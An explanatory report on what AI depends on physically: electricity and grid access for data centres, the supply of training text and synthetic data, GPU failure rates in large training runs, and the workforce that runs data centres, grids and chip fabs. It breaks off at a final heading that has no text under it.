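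Data centres may be able to connect sooner if they agree to use less power from the grid when demand is highest. Engineers design grids for those few hours, so much of the equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. The IEA calculates that existing power systems could take all the data centres it expects by 2035 if these reduced their demand for 9 to 88 hours a year (0.1 to 1% of the time). They could run on batteries during those hours, or postpone work that isn't urgent. But a company that rents space to others may not know which tasks can wait, and its contracts may penalise interruptions. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so a discount on the bill is a much weaker incentive than the chance to connect several years earlier.

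**Permits and local consent.** A project that has turbines, transformers and a place in the queue can still fail if local people or officials object. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents and regulators blocked or delayed 20 American projects with $98 billion of planned investment. People worry about noise, pollution, electricity bills and water. According to Van de Graaf, two thirds of the data centres built in the United States since 2022 are in water-scarce regions. Singapore stopped approving new sites in 2019 and now allows some under strict efficiency rules. In 2022, Ireland's grid operator froze new projects that could not generate their own power.

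The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. American states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 did not generally see larger price rises, because more customers can share the fixed cost of the grid. But state averages can hide increases near clusters of data centres. Regulators or utilities in 24 states have approved or proposed special terms for data centres, including minimum bills and fees for leaving early.

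### What makes AI a difficult customer

Older data centres draw a fairly constant amount of power. AI sites use much more power for their size, and their demand can change suddenly.

A rack of Nvidia's Ampere chips, released in 2020, held 32 chips and drew about 13 kilowatts. A rack of the later Blackwell chips holds 72 and draws 130 kilowatts, and Nvidia has announced 600-kilowatt racks for its Rubin generation. At such levels, the cables and converters that supply the power could take up as much room as the computers. Engineers are therefore moving from 400 volts to 800. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power. Because the heat lost in a cable is proportional to the square of the current, a copper cable with a quarter of the cross-section then loses no more heat than before.

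The IEA compares the heat from one advanced server rack to that of 30 household gas boilers. The choice of cooling system largely fixes a building's efficiency for its lifetime. The best large sites use 10 to 20% more electricity than their computers need, while older sites use 50 to 70% more and are difficult and expensive to convert.

Power demand changes suddenly because the thousands of chips in a training run calculate at the same time and pause together to exchange results. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of a site's rated load within a second. In one documented case, a block of training machines went from 6 megawatts to 30 in a quarter of a second. A typical fast gas turbine that is already running can change its output by about half its capacity per minute. For a 30-megawatt turbine, that is about 15 megawatts a minute, so it would need more than a minute and a half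 to match that increase.

A battery can fill this gap with little energy, but it has to deliver very high power almost immediately. In this example, the shortfall starts at 24 megawatts and shrinks to nothing over 96 seconds, which adds up to about a third of a megawatt-hour. Capacitors, which react faster than batteries, handle the shortest swings and keep the batteries from wearing out. Operators can also run useless calculations on the chips during pauses, which smooths demand but wastes electricity.

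Without such measures, the swings can damage equipment on the site and disturb the voltage for its neighbours. Data centres had about 5 gigawatts of large batteries in 2025, in addition to their emergency batteries for power cuts, and the IEA expects 20 to 25 gigawatts by 2030. This adds another dependence on a single country, China, which has about 99% of the capacity to make the most common type of battery for this purpose. China also refines 99% of the world's gallium, a metal in some of the chips that control power inside the racks.

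### Can a data centre leave the grid?

If a grid connection takes five years or more, a developer may prefer to build a power station next to the data centre. The largest projects announced in 2025 were campuses of several gigawatts that would run on their own power stations, without the grid, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Nearly all the plans rely on natural gas, and most are in the United States, where gas is cheap.

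A private power station needs much more generating capacity than its data centre uses. Operators typically want power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A gas turbine is available for only 85 to 95% of the year because of breakdowns and maintenance. On a grid, hundreds of other power stations make up for one that stops, but an isolated site needs its own spare generators.

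A data centre that needs 1 gigawatt could buy ten 100-megawatt turbines. But if each is available 95% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will be working only about 60% of the time. With 13 turbines, the site would still be short of power for about 27 hours a year, and with 16, for around three minutes a year. Spencer and Singh get similar results for a range of turbines and reliability targets, and conclude that the power station's capacity must exceed demand by 30 to 70%.

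An AI company could probably afford the six spare turbines, which would add about 3% to the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. At $2,000 per kilowatt, the turbines would cost $1.2 billion, while an advanced AI data centre of that size costs at least $40 billion including its chips, or $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Running costs are a bigger disadvantage in Europe, where Spencer and Singh estimate that on-site gas power costs $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average industrial electricity price of $150.

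The larger problem is getting the turbines. Developers who generate their own power rather than wait for a grid connection have to wait for turbines, and they need more of them than a utility would to supply the same site. Some instead use fuel cells, large piston engines or small turbines derived from aircraft engines, but manufacturing capacity for these is also limited. Spencer and Singh doubt that on-site power will be faster than the grid for most large projects.

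Construction figures support their doubt so far. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 planned on-site power stations totaling 50 gigawatts. In February 2026, builders had not started on 75% of this capacity. They were clearing land for another 10%, 11% had visible structures, and about 5% was complete, the same share as a year before. BloombergNEF, a research firm, used permits and company announcements to estimate on-site capacity worldwide. It found 2 gigawatts in operation and 114 planned, of which about 7.5 were under construction, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

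By mid-2026, American developers had proposed 189 gigawatts of on-site gas power, about twice as much as six months earlier, according to the research group Global Energy Monitor, cited in Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*. In the past, only about 30% of proposed American gas plants of all kinds have gone into operation. Two thirds of the gas projects the group tracks had no confirmed turbine manufacturer, International Business Times UK's *A Close Look Behind the Boom in Gas-Fired Power Projects* reports. The IEA projects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power worldwide by 2030. Excluding spare turbines, this would meet 9 to 20 gigawatts of demand. In the United States, it would cover 6 to 13% of the growth in data centre capacity.

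The largest completed example, Colossus 2's predecessor in Tennessee, also came to rely on the grid for part of its supply. It started with more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, and its owner reduced their number once a 150-megawatt grid connection and 150 megawatts of batteries were ready. Many other developers say their gas plants are temporary and will later serve as backup.

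A site that stays off the grid still needs fuel from elsewhere. If one pipeline supplies all 16 turbines in the example above, a fault in that pipeline leaves all of them without fuel, including the spares. Whoever runs the pipeline can also cut off the supply. The site's operator can store diesel or other liquid fuel on site, but has to refill the tanks during a long interruption.

The source of the fuel matters a great deal. In 2026, the crisis that cut off Qatar's helium also temporarily removed nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, the form in which ships carry natural gas. Wholesale electricity prices in the European Union and Japan were over 30% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, while prices in the United States, which produces its own gas, hardly changed. An American data centre with its own gas plant would have avoided most of the disruption. One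 in Pakistan or Bangladesh, where fuel shortages forced people to use less electricity, would have struggled to get enough power.

### Solar, nuclear and orbital power

Solar panels need no fuel deliveries, but they produce nothing at night. Even in a sunny region, a panel's average output over the year is only about a quarter of its maximum. A data centre that uses a constant gigawatt would therefore need at least 4 gigawatts of panels and around 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries for a 14-hour night, with more for cloudy weeks. Technology companies usually sign contracts with solar and wind farms elsewhere and take their electricity from the grid. By 2027, the electricity bought under these contracts should equal about half of what commercial data centres use in a year, but the electricity that reaches the chips at any given hour may still come from gas or coal. The IEA finds that wind, solar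 and batteries together can match up to 80% of a data centre's demand hour by hour at a competitive cost, and that matching the rest costs much more.

Nuclear reactors run day and night and need refuelling only every year or two. Data centre companies signed firm contracts for 7.1 gigawatts from conventional reactors between 2024 and early 2026. Most of these reactors already exist, so the contracts often secure power that other customers would have used. One exception is the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner plans to restart in 2027 to supply Microsoft with about 835 megawatts. Companies have also made agreements for 45 gigawatts from small modular reactors, a new type that would be assembled from factory-made parts. Most of these agreements are conditional, and the IEA does not expect the first commercial reactors until around 2030.

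Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, where solar panels can be in sunlight almost all the time and the companies don't need approval from grid operators or neighbours. In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with only one Nvidia H100 chip, and Google planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. Cooling is harder in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. At room temperature, a perfect radiator gives off about 460 watts per square metre from each side. A radiator for Colossus 2's computers would have to cover about one square kilometre, even without counting the heat it would absorb from the Sun and the Earth.

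## Does AI still need data made by people?

Training an AI model takes data as well as chips and electricity. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, have learned mostly from web pages, books and code written by people. The compute used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. But the supply of usable web text grows by less than 10% a year, as Nicola Jones reported in Nature in December 2024. AI companies have found other material to train on, which works best for tasks where a computer can check the answer.

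### Why more compute calls for more text

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a model with more weights and one that trains on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best balance by training more than 400 models of different sizes. They described the results with a formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

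The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights (parameters), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. The researchers fitted A, B, α and β to their experiments. Adding weights shrinks only the second term and adding text shrinks only the third, so increasing one without the other gradually stops helping.

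The exponents α and β were similar, which makes the best ratio of tokens to weights nearly the same at every scale, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives. The ratio was about 20 tokens per weight, and most large models of the time were far below it. Google DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher.

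For a model with 1 trillion weights, they estimated that the best amount of text would be 21.2 trillion tokens, or about 17 trillion words. At six calculations per weight and token, the compute would be:

6 × 10¹² × 21.2 × 10¹² ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ calculations

A developer with 100 times as much compute should use about ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, or 216 trillion tokens.

Developers now often go far beyond 20 tokens per weight, because a small model trained on more text can match a larger one and costs less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens for each. This practice, known as overtraining, uses up text even faster.

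### The 2024 forecast

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text there is and when AI companies would be using all of it. They started from the size of Google's search index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Given the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is useless for training, and they judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it. They also counted each usable token several times, because models can benefit from repeated training on the same text. This gave an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

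The largest training datasets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The researchers combined this trend with a projection of compute and estimated an 80% chance that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Moderate overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027, and extreme overtraining to 2025.

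A 2022 version of the study predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that about half of a good dataset had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such collections, and that repeating text did little harm. These two findings raised the estimated stock of text at least tenfold.

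As of late 2026, the datasets that developers have described are still well below 300 trillion tokens. Most of the figures below come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a list of models whose weights are free to download. The figures for the last two models come from their technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Year | Training tokens | Synthetic share |
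|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | None |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 2024 | 10 trillion | About 55% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 2025 | 40 trillion | Not given |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 trillion | Not given |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | 2025 | 17 trillion | About 47% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 2026 | 28.5 trillion | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion | Not given |
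| Motif 3 | Motif | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | Not given |

The largest of these datasets is 13% of the estimated stock. The published datasets have also grown more slowly than the trend of 2.4-fold a year, which would have turned the 10 trillion tokens of 2024 into nearly 60 trillion in 2026. The counts are only roughly comparable, because each developer divides text into tokens differently. For example, Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with the methods several other developers use.

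The companies with the strongest models do not publish the size of their datasets, and they may be much closer to the limit. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. If xAI had used all of that compute to train on text at 20 tokens per weight, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. With 100 times as many tokens per weight, which *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes as the upper end for leading models, it would have needed about 410 trillion, more than the central estimate of the whole stock of text. So the forecast could prove right or wrong, depending on choices that the companies keep secret.

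One reason for the slower growth is that companies put more of their compute into training models to reason, which needs less new text. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the press reported in late 2024 that larger training runs on text no longer produced worthwhile gains, and many people found OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointing in February 2025.

Ordinary text also teaches some skills better than others. *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, was tested repeatedly while it trained on 4.2 trillion tokens of general text. The last 1.7 trillion tokens added only 2.6 points on MMLU and 2 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but almost 15 points on a variant of GSM8K with changed names and numbers. Each mathematics test used no more than 200 questions, so chance may explain part of the difference.

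### Who may collect the text

An estimate of how much text exists doesn't show how much of it companies may use. Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues examined the most widely used, highest-quality web sources. Jones reports that the share of text in these sources that was off limits to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20 and 33% in 2024. Site owners usually state such limits in a file that crawlers are supposed to read, or in their terms of use. Neither prevents a crawler from collecting the pages, though some sites also block crawlers. A company that downloaded the pages earlier still has its copy, so new restrictions mainly hurt latecomers and academics.

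Copyright holders have also gone to court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight other American newspapers followed in April 2024. AI companies reply that a model may learn from published work as a person does, and that American law permits this as "fair use". In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), a federal judge in California accepted that argument for books Anthropic had bought and scanned, but not for its library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over those copies.

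Printed books are therefore attractive as training material. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体, reports that AI companies are buying used books in single orders of 1,000 to 1 million copies, and that booksellers' sales have risen fivefold within months. Other owners are granting access to their material on conditions. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) reports that one academic publisher has let AI research products look up passages in selected books.

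AI also reduces the supply of new public text. Programmers once posted more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow, a website where other programmers answer them. Within two years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the number fell below 50,000, according to 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026). The article cites a study of 24,304 active contributors in which the most skilled and respected were more likely to leave. Many programmers now ask a chatbot instead. The company that runs the chatbot can see the exchange, but other AI developers cannot collect it from the web.

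The shortage is worse in some languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

### Getting more out of the same text

The simplest way to get more out of a dataset is to train on it more than once. Each pass changes the weights only slightly, so the model can learn more from the next. In experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, a model learned as much from four passes over a dataset as from one pass over a dataset four times the size, but further passes soon brought much less. Repetition does not extend the 2024 forecast, because its figure of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for repeated training.

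Developers can also keep adding weights while the amount of text stays the same. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, this shrinks A / N^α towards zero but leaves B / D^β unchanged. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could improve models as much as a 100-fold increase in compute with enough text to match. After that, progress would level off, and the resulting models would be expensive to run.

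Better selection has probably helped more. *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. By 2025, better datasets had cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The largest of these training runs used 10¹⁹ calculations, about a fifty-millionth of the number used to train Grok 4. Careful selection may help large models less, because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

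Careful data selection also helps larger open models. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, matches Alibaba's Qwen3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens, according to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*. But most public datasets are selected from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a selection.

### When a model learns from AI-written text

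Synthetic data is training material that AI systems or simulations produce. In one common method, a model rewrites a web page as a textbook passage or a set of questions and answers. The facts still come from the original author, but the new version may be easier for a model to learn from.

DatologyAI, which sells data preparation and assembled the dataset for Trinity Large, reports that its rewritten web text clearly outperforms other public synthetic datasets. It has an interest in that result, but it also warns that there is "no silver bullet" and that developers have to get many choices right at once. Another company, Pleias, trained two small models entirely on synthetic text, but it generated that text from 50,000 Wikipedia articles written by volunteers. It produced 200 billion tokens, or about 4 million per article.

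Training on AI-written text can also make models worse, an effect known as model collapse. Suppose that 1% of a collection of texts mention a certain rare disease, and that a new model trains on 100 texts generated by an older one. Even if the older model reproduces the proportions perfectly, there is a substantial chance that none of the 100 texts mentions the disease:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

In that case, the new model learns nothing about the disease, and neither does any later model that trains only on its output. Real datasets are much larger, but they also contain much rarer facts, styles and languages, which can disappear in the same way. Errors can also build up. Jones describes an image model that trained partly on synthetic faces and began to draw strange hash marks on faces.

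Collapse is most likely when each generation's output replaces the previous data and nothing from outside corrects it. If the original texts stay in the collection, the disease in the example cannot vanish. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and synthetic data limited the damage. Checking the output also helps. For example, a program that runs AI-written code and discards whatever fails adds information the model did not have.

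Developers who collect new web pages can also take in AI-written text by accident. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts. For each problem, developers have the model generate many solutions and use a program to check them. They then adjust the model's weights to make the successful approaches more likely. The checks keep most errors out of the material the model learns from.

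This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it never does, there is nothing to reinforce. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, developers have to pay for all 1,000 to get one correct solution. They therefore usually begin with a model that has already learned a lot from human text.

Some narrower systems learned without human examples. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry was trained on 100 million synthetic examples to solve geometry problems. Language models have since gained a lot from reinforcement learning too, which *pretraining progress is mostly data* credits with much of the progress of the past two years.

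In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. AI is also becoming common in everyday research. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before formal review) acknowledged using AI in August, up from 4% in April. In 6% of them, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution.

These results could suggest that AI no longer needs human data. They are hard to reconcile with the essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, which argues that models do well only on the kinds of task they have trained on and show "no notable signs of generalization". Nobody had written down the new proofs, so the models could not have copied them.

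But the models that found the proofs had first learned from a huge body of human mathematics, including the definitions and techniques they used. They did not need human feedback on each attempt. A proof checker, a program that tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results, can examine a great many attempts with little computing power. People built these checkers, and someone still has to confirm that the formal version of a problem means what mathematicians intended.

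Few other fields have such an easy and reliable test. To find out whether a drug works, researchers have to give it to patients and wait. Only readers can say whether an explanation is clear, and they may disagree. Software can be tested only in part, because automated tests can show that a program gives the right outputs but not that it is the program the customer wanted. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to learn from real-world observations and experiments to surpass human knowledge of the world.

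### What people still supply

Paying people to write ordinary text would not make up for a shortage. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people, each typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

AI companies instead pay for smaller amounts of work that is hard to find on the web. Doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts write difficult tasks and sample answers, compare a model's responses, or write rubrics, which list the points a good answer should contain. Another model can use a rubric to grade thousands of attempts, so an hour of an expert's time contributes much more to training than an hour of ordinary writing. A rubric can still reward the wrong thing, such as an answer that mentions every point but gives bad advice, so experts also need to check the grading.

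Mercor, one company that recruits such experts, depends on the biggest AI companies for its rapid growth, according to The Information. AI companies rarely reveal how much they spend on this work. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that far more was spent on compute than on data, and they expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Compute spending has since grown. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute, including infrastructure, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

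Private records are another possible source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Using all of it would be a serious breach of privacy, and no single company has access to everything. Even then, it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a stock ten times as large would last only this much longer:

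log 10 ÷ log 2.4 ≈ 2.6 years

Companies can more easily use data from their own customers. Meta, for example, trains models on audio and images from its virtual-reality headsets, while the video-call company Zoom rules out such use in its terms of service. Conversations with chatbots may be especially useful because they show what people want and where the answers fail. If a programmer corrects an AI system's code, the correction is a new training example from an expert.

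Pictures and video contain information that people rarely put into words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from 10 trillion tokens. But Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the images and video on the web are the equivalent of only about 1,650 trillion tokens, which they consider too little to prevent a shortage.

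Training robots requires recordings of physical work, and there is no equivalent of the web for such recordings. Lorica writes that one company has trained its system on more than a million hours of video of people. Another project used software to turn about 1,900 hours of footage, filmed from the worker's point of view, into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots, but people had to do the work on camera first.

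## What work do people do to keep AI running?

Once a model is in use, people still have to keep it running. Technicians replace failed parts in data centres, grid operators match electricity supply to demand, drivers and pipeline crews deliver fuel, and engineers maintain the factories that make new chips. Software has taken over much of the monitoring in these jobs but little of the physical work.

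| Place | Largely automatic | Still done by people |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Detecting faults, restarting jobs, moving work to spare machines | Replacing chips, cables and pumps; repairing leaks; tracing faults that give no error message |
| Power grid | Second-by-second balancing; cutting off faulty lines | Planning; repairing lines and power stations; restarting after a blackout |
| Fuel and spare parts | Controlling pipeline pressure; tracking stocks | Driving, loading and pipeline repair |
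| Fab | Carrying wafers between machines; running each step | Installing, calibrating and repairing machines; finding the causes of defects |

### Faults in the data centre

Large training runs are a good record of how often AI hardware fails, because one broken chip can stop the whole run and engineers log every stop. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these stops, faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72, software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35.

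A stop delays training but doesn't destroy the work done so far, because the system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume. After a fault, software finds the broken machine, replaces it with a spare and restarts from the last checkpoint. Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days, and more than 90% of the time went to useful training. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that in an earlier Meta run, which trained OPT-175B, dealing with failures took up 56% of the training time.

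Software can fix some faults by restarting the program, and others by resetting the chip or rebooting the server. If none of these works, the software can only leave the machine out of the job until a technician replaces the faulty part. Technicians also clean filters, check the coolant, repair leaks and test the generators.

Meta's hardware has become more reliable since Llama 3. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring training job on about 32,000 chips. With eight chips to a server, the Llama 3 figure works out at 3.8. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, the same share as before, but high-bandwidth memory had replaced faulty processors as the main cause. Cooling and temperature sensors caused only three of nearly 700 interruptions, but staff were looking after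 the cooling, so this doesn't show how long it would work without them.

Failures are a bigger problem in larger systems. With 100,000 chips, Meta saw a failure every 18 minutes. If failures had increased only in proportion to the number of chips, the smaller job's rate would have meant one about every 50 minutes. Restarting everything took up to 10 minutes, which left 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. Meta's engineers therefore divided the chips into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and that group later copies the current weights from the others and rejoins. This reduced the delay to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

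Handling some faults is still hard to automate. A damaged chip can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by this and similar numerical problems to seven servers. The investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion weights had suddenly jumped to enormous values. Meta has since built a tool that runs the same calculation on several servers and compares the results.

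Smaller operators have similar trouble. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean training cluster with 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which had 17 failures in 55 days. When training stopped, the software tried to restart it about every 11 minutes. Only 4 of 12 such series of attempts (33%) succeeded, compared with 12.5% of manual recoveries. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours without. Lablup makes the software that managed the cluster, and 12 cases are too few to establish how much better automatic recovery is. On the same project, it took people from five organisations to find a storage problem that appeared only when about 60 servers ran together.

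### How long the chips would last

The Llama 3 record gives a rough estimate of how quickly a data centre would lose its chips if nobody repaired anything. Counting every GPU and high-bandwidth memory fault as a dead chip, the annual loss is:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

If the same fraction f of the surviving chips fails each year, the share still working after t years is:

share working = (1 − f)^t

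At a failure rate of 9% a year, this gives 0.91⁵ ≈ 62% after five years. The result depends heavily on that rate. The same calculation for Meta's newer job, counting only faults in processors and their high-bandwidth memory, gives a rate of about 3% a year.

Losses were far higher on Titan, a much older supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. The GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives a loss of about 30% a year from that average.

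| Source of the failure rate | Chips lost per year | Working after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's newer job | 3% | 97% | 86% | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 9% | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| Titan | 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% |

The Llama 3 row probably overstates the losses, because many faults don't permanently disable the chip. *Leto* (2026) cites findings that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. If those shares applied to Llama 3's chip faults, 2.5% to 7% of the chips would be permanently lost each year, and 70% to 88% would survive for five years.

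Failure rates also change over a machine's life. Titan's replacement GPUs, installed in 2017, lasted much longer than the ones they replaced. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% after engineers dealt with recurring faults. Without those engineers, early defects would remain, and wear could also push the rate back up as the machines aged.

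The formula leaves out everything around the chip. According to *ReviveMoE*, IBM has reported that 2 to 5% of the hardware in its AI infrastructure fails each month, and many failures need repair by the manufacturer. If each failure permanently removed a machine, only 5 to 30% of the machines would be left after five years.

It also assumes that chips fail independently, although hundreds may share a cooling loop or a power supply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of chips depends on four such systems. Each system has two units but needs only one, and each unit has a 10% chance of failing in a year. Without repairs, the chance that all four systems still work after five years is about 48%. Including these shared failures lowers the expected share of usable chips from 62% to 30%.

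A large model also needs several working chips close together. If 9% of chips failed each year and none were repaired or replaced, only about 2% of eight-chip servers would have all eight working after five years. A site that started with 100,000 chips would still have nearly 300 complete servers, each able to run a model that fits on one server. Software could also combine the working chips in damaged servers, though connections between servers are slower than those within them. The site would therefore lose its ability to train large models long before it lost its last working copy of a model.

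Spare machines can delay the decline. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of records from the American supercomputer Delta to project that larger systems would need 5 to 20% extra capacity, assuming that technicians return repaired machines to service. Without repairs, a 20% reserve would cover about two years of losses at 9% a year.

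### Electricity, fuel and spare parts

At every moment, a grid has to produce almost exactly as much electricity as its customers use. If demand rises above supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. Automatic controls respond within seconds by raising the output of some power stations. If the imbalance becomes too great, other devices disconnect customers or generators to protect the equipment.

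Human grid operators decide which power stations should be ready in the next few hours, when a line can be out of service for repair, and how to reroute electricity after a fault. Most power stations need electricity from outside to start, so after a large blackout operators begin with the few that don't and reconnect the others step by step. Field crews repair lines, replace equipment and cut back trees. Official statistics count these workers for the grid as a whole, so there is no clear figure for how many of them AI needs.

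A power station's fuel determines how often it needs deliveries. Coal plants depend on trains or ships and on machinery that moves coal from the yard to the boilers. Gas plants get their fuel through pipelines, whose compressors need maintenance and energy. Nuclear reactors seldom need new fuel but need trained staff at all times. Solar panels, wind turbines and dams don't need fuel, but technicians still have to repair them.

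Spare parts are harder to replace than fuel when stocks run out. A utility without a spare transformer may have to run part of its network at reduced capacity for years. Data centres can keep pumps, cables and servers in a storeroom, but someone has to restock it, and the replacement chips come from fabs that also need workers.

### The people who run the fabs

The American chip industry employed about 345,000 people in 2023, according to *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. About 236,000 people made chips or the machines that make them. The United States then had 12% of the world's chip fabrication. If other countries needed as many people for the same output, the world total for this work would be around 2 million. This estimate is rough, because the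 American figure includes machine makers and countries produce different kinds of chip. Most of these people also make chips for phones, cars and other products unrelated to AI.

Scientists and engineers make up 39% of the American chip fabrication workforce. They develop the production steps and find out why chips are defective. Technicians install, calibrate and repair the machines. They hold nearly half of the jobs in chip factories, and in 2022, 82% of those jobs required no more than a high school diploma.

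New workers in chip factories need further training even if they have a diploma. Companies told the US Bureau of Industry and Security in 2023 that engineers from other industries typically need one to two years of additional training. Colleges in Arizona worked with Intel and TSMC on a ten-day introductory course for technicians, but it covers only the basics, such as how to behave in a cleanroom. Intel's apprenticeship for the technicians who look after a factory's electrical, vacuum and chemical systems takes a year. New workers also rely on experienced colleagues for know-how that nobody has written down.

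The industry was short of about 13,000 workers in 2022, including 7,000 engineers and 4,000 technicians and tradespeople. Karsten and Koslosky cite forecasts of 70,000 to 120,000 additional jobs by the early 2030s. More than 900 people completed the Arizona course, but many of those surveyed were still looking for work because employers had slowed hiring. Companies worry more about finding people with advanced degrees. In 2024, international students accounted for six in ten advanced-degree graduates in the relevant American engineering and computing programmes, so immigration rules affect how many of them the industry can hire.

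Building a fab requires a separate workforce. Major projects in Arizona and Ohio have reportedly run late and over budget because too few electricians and pipefitters had cleanroom experience. Some maintenance also depends on outside specialists, such as ASML's engineers.

### If all the staff left

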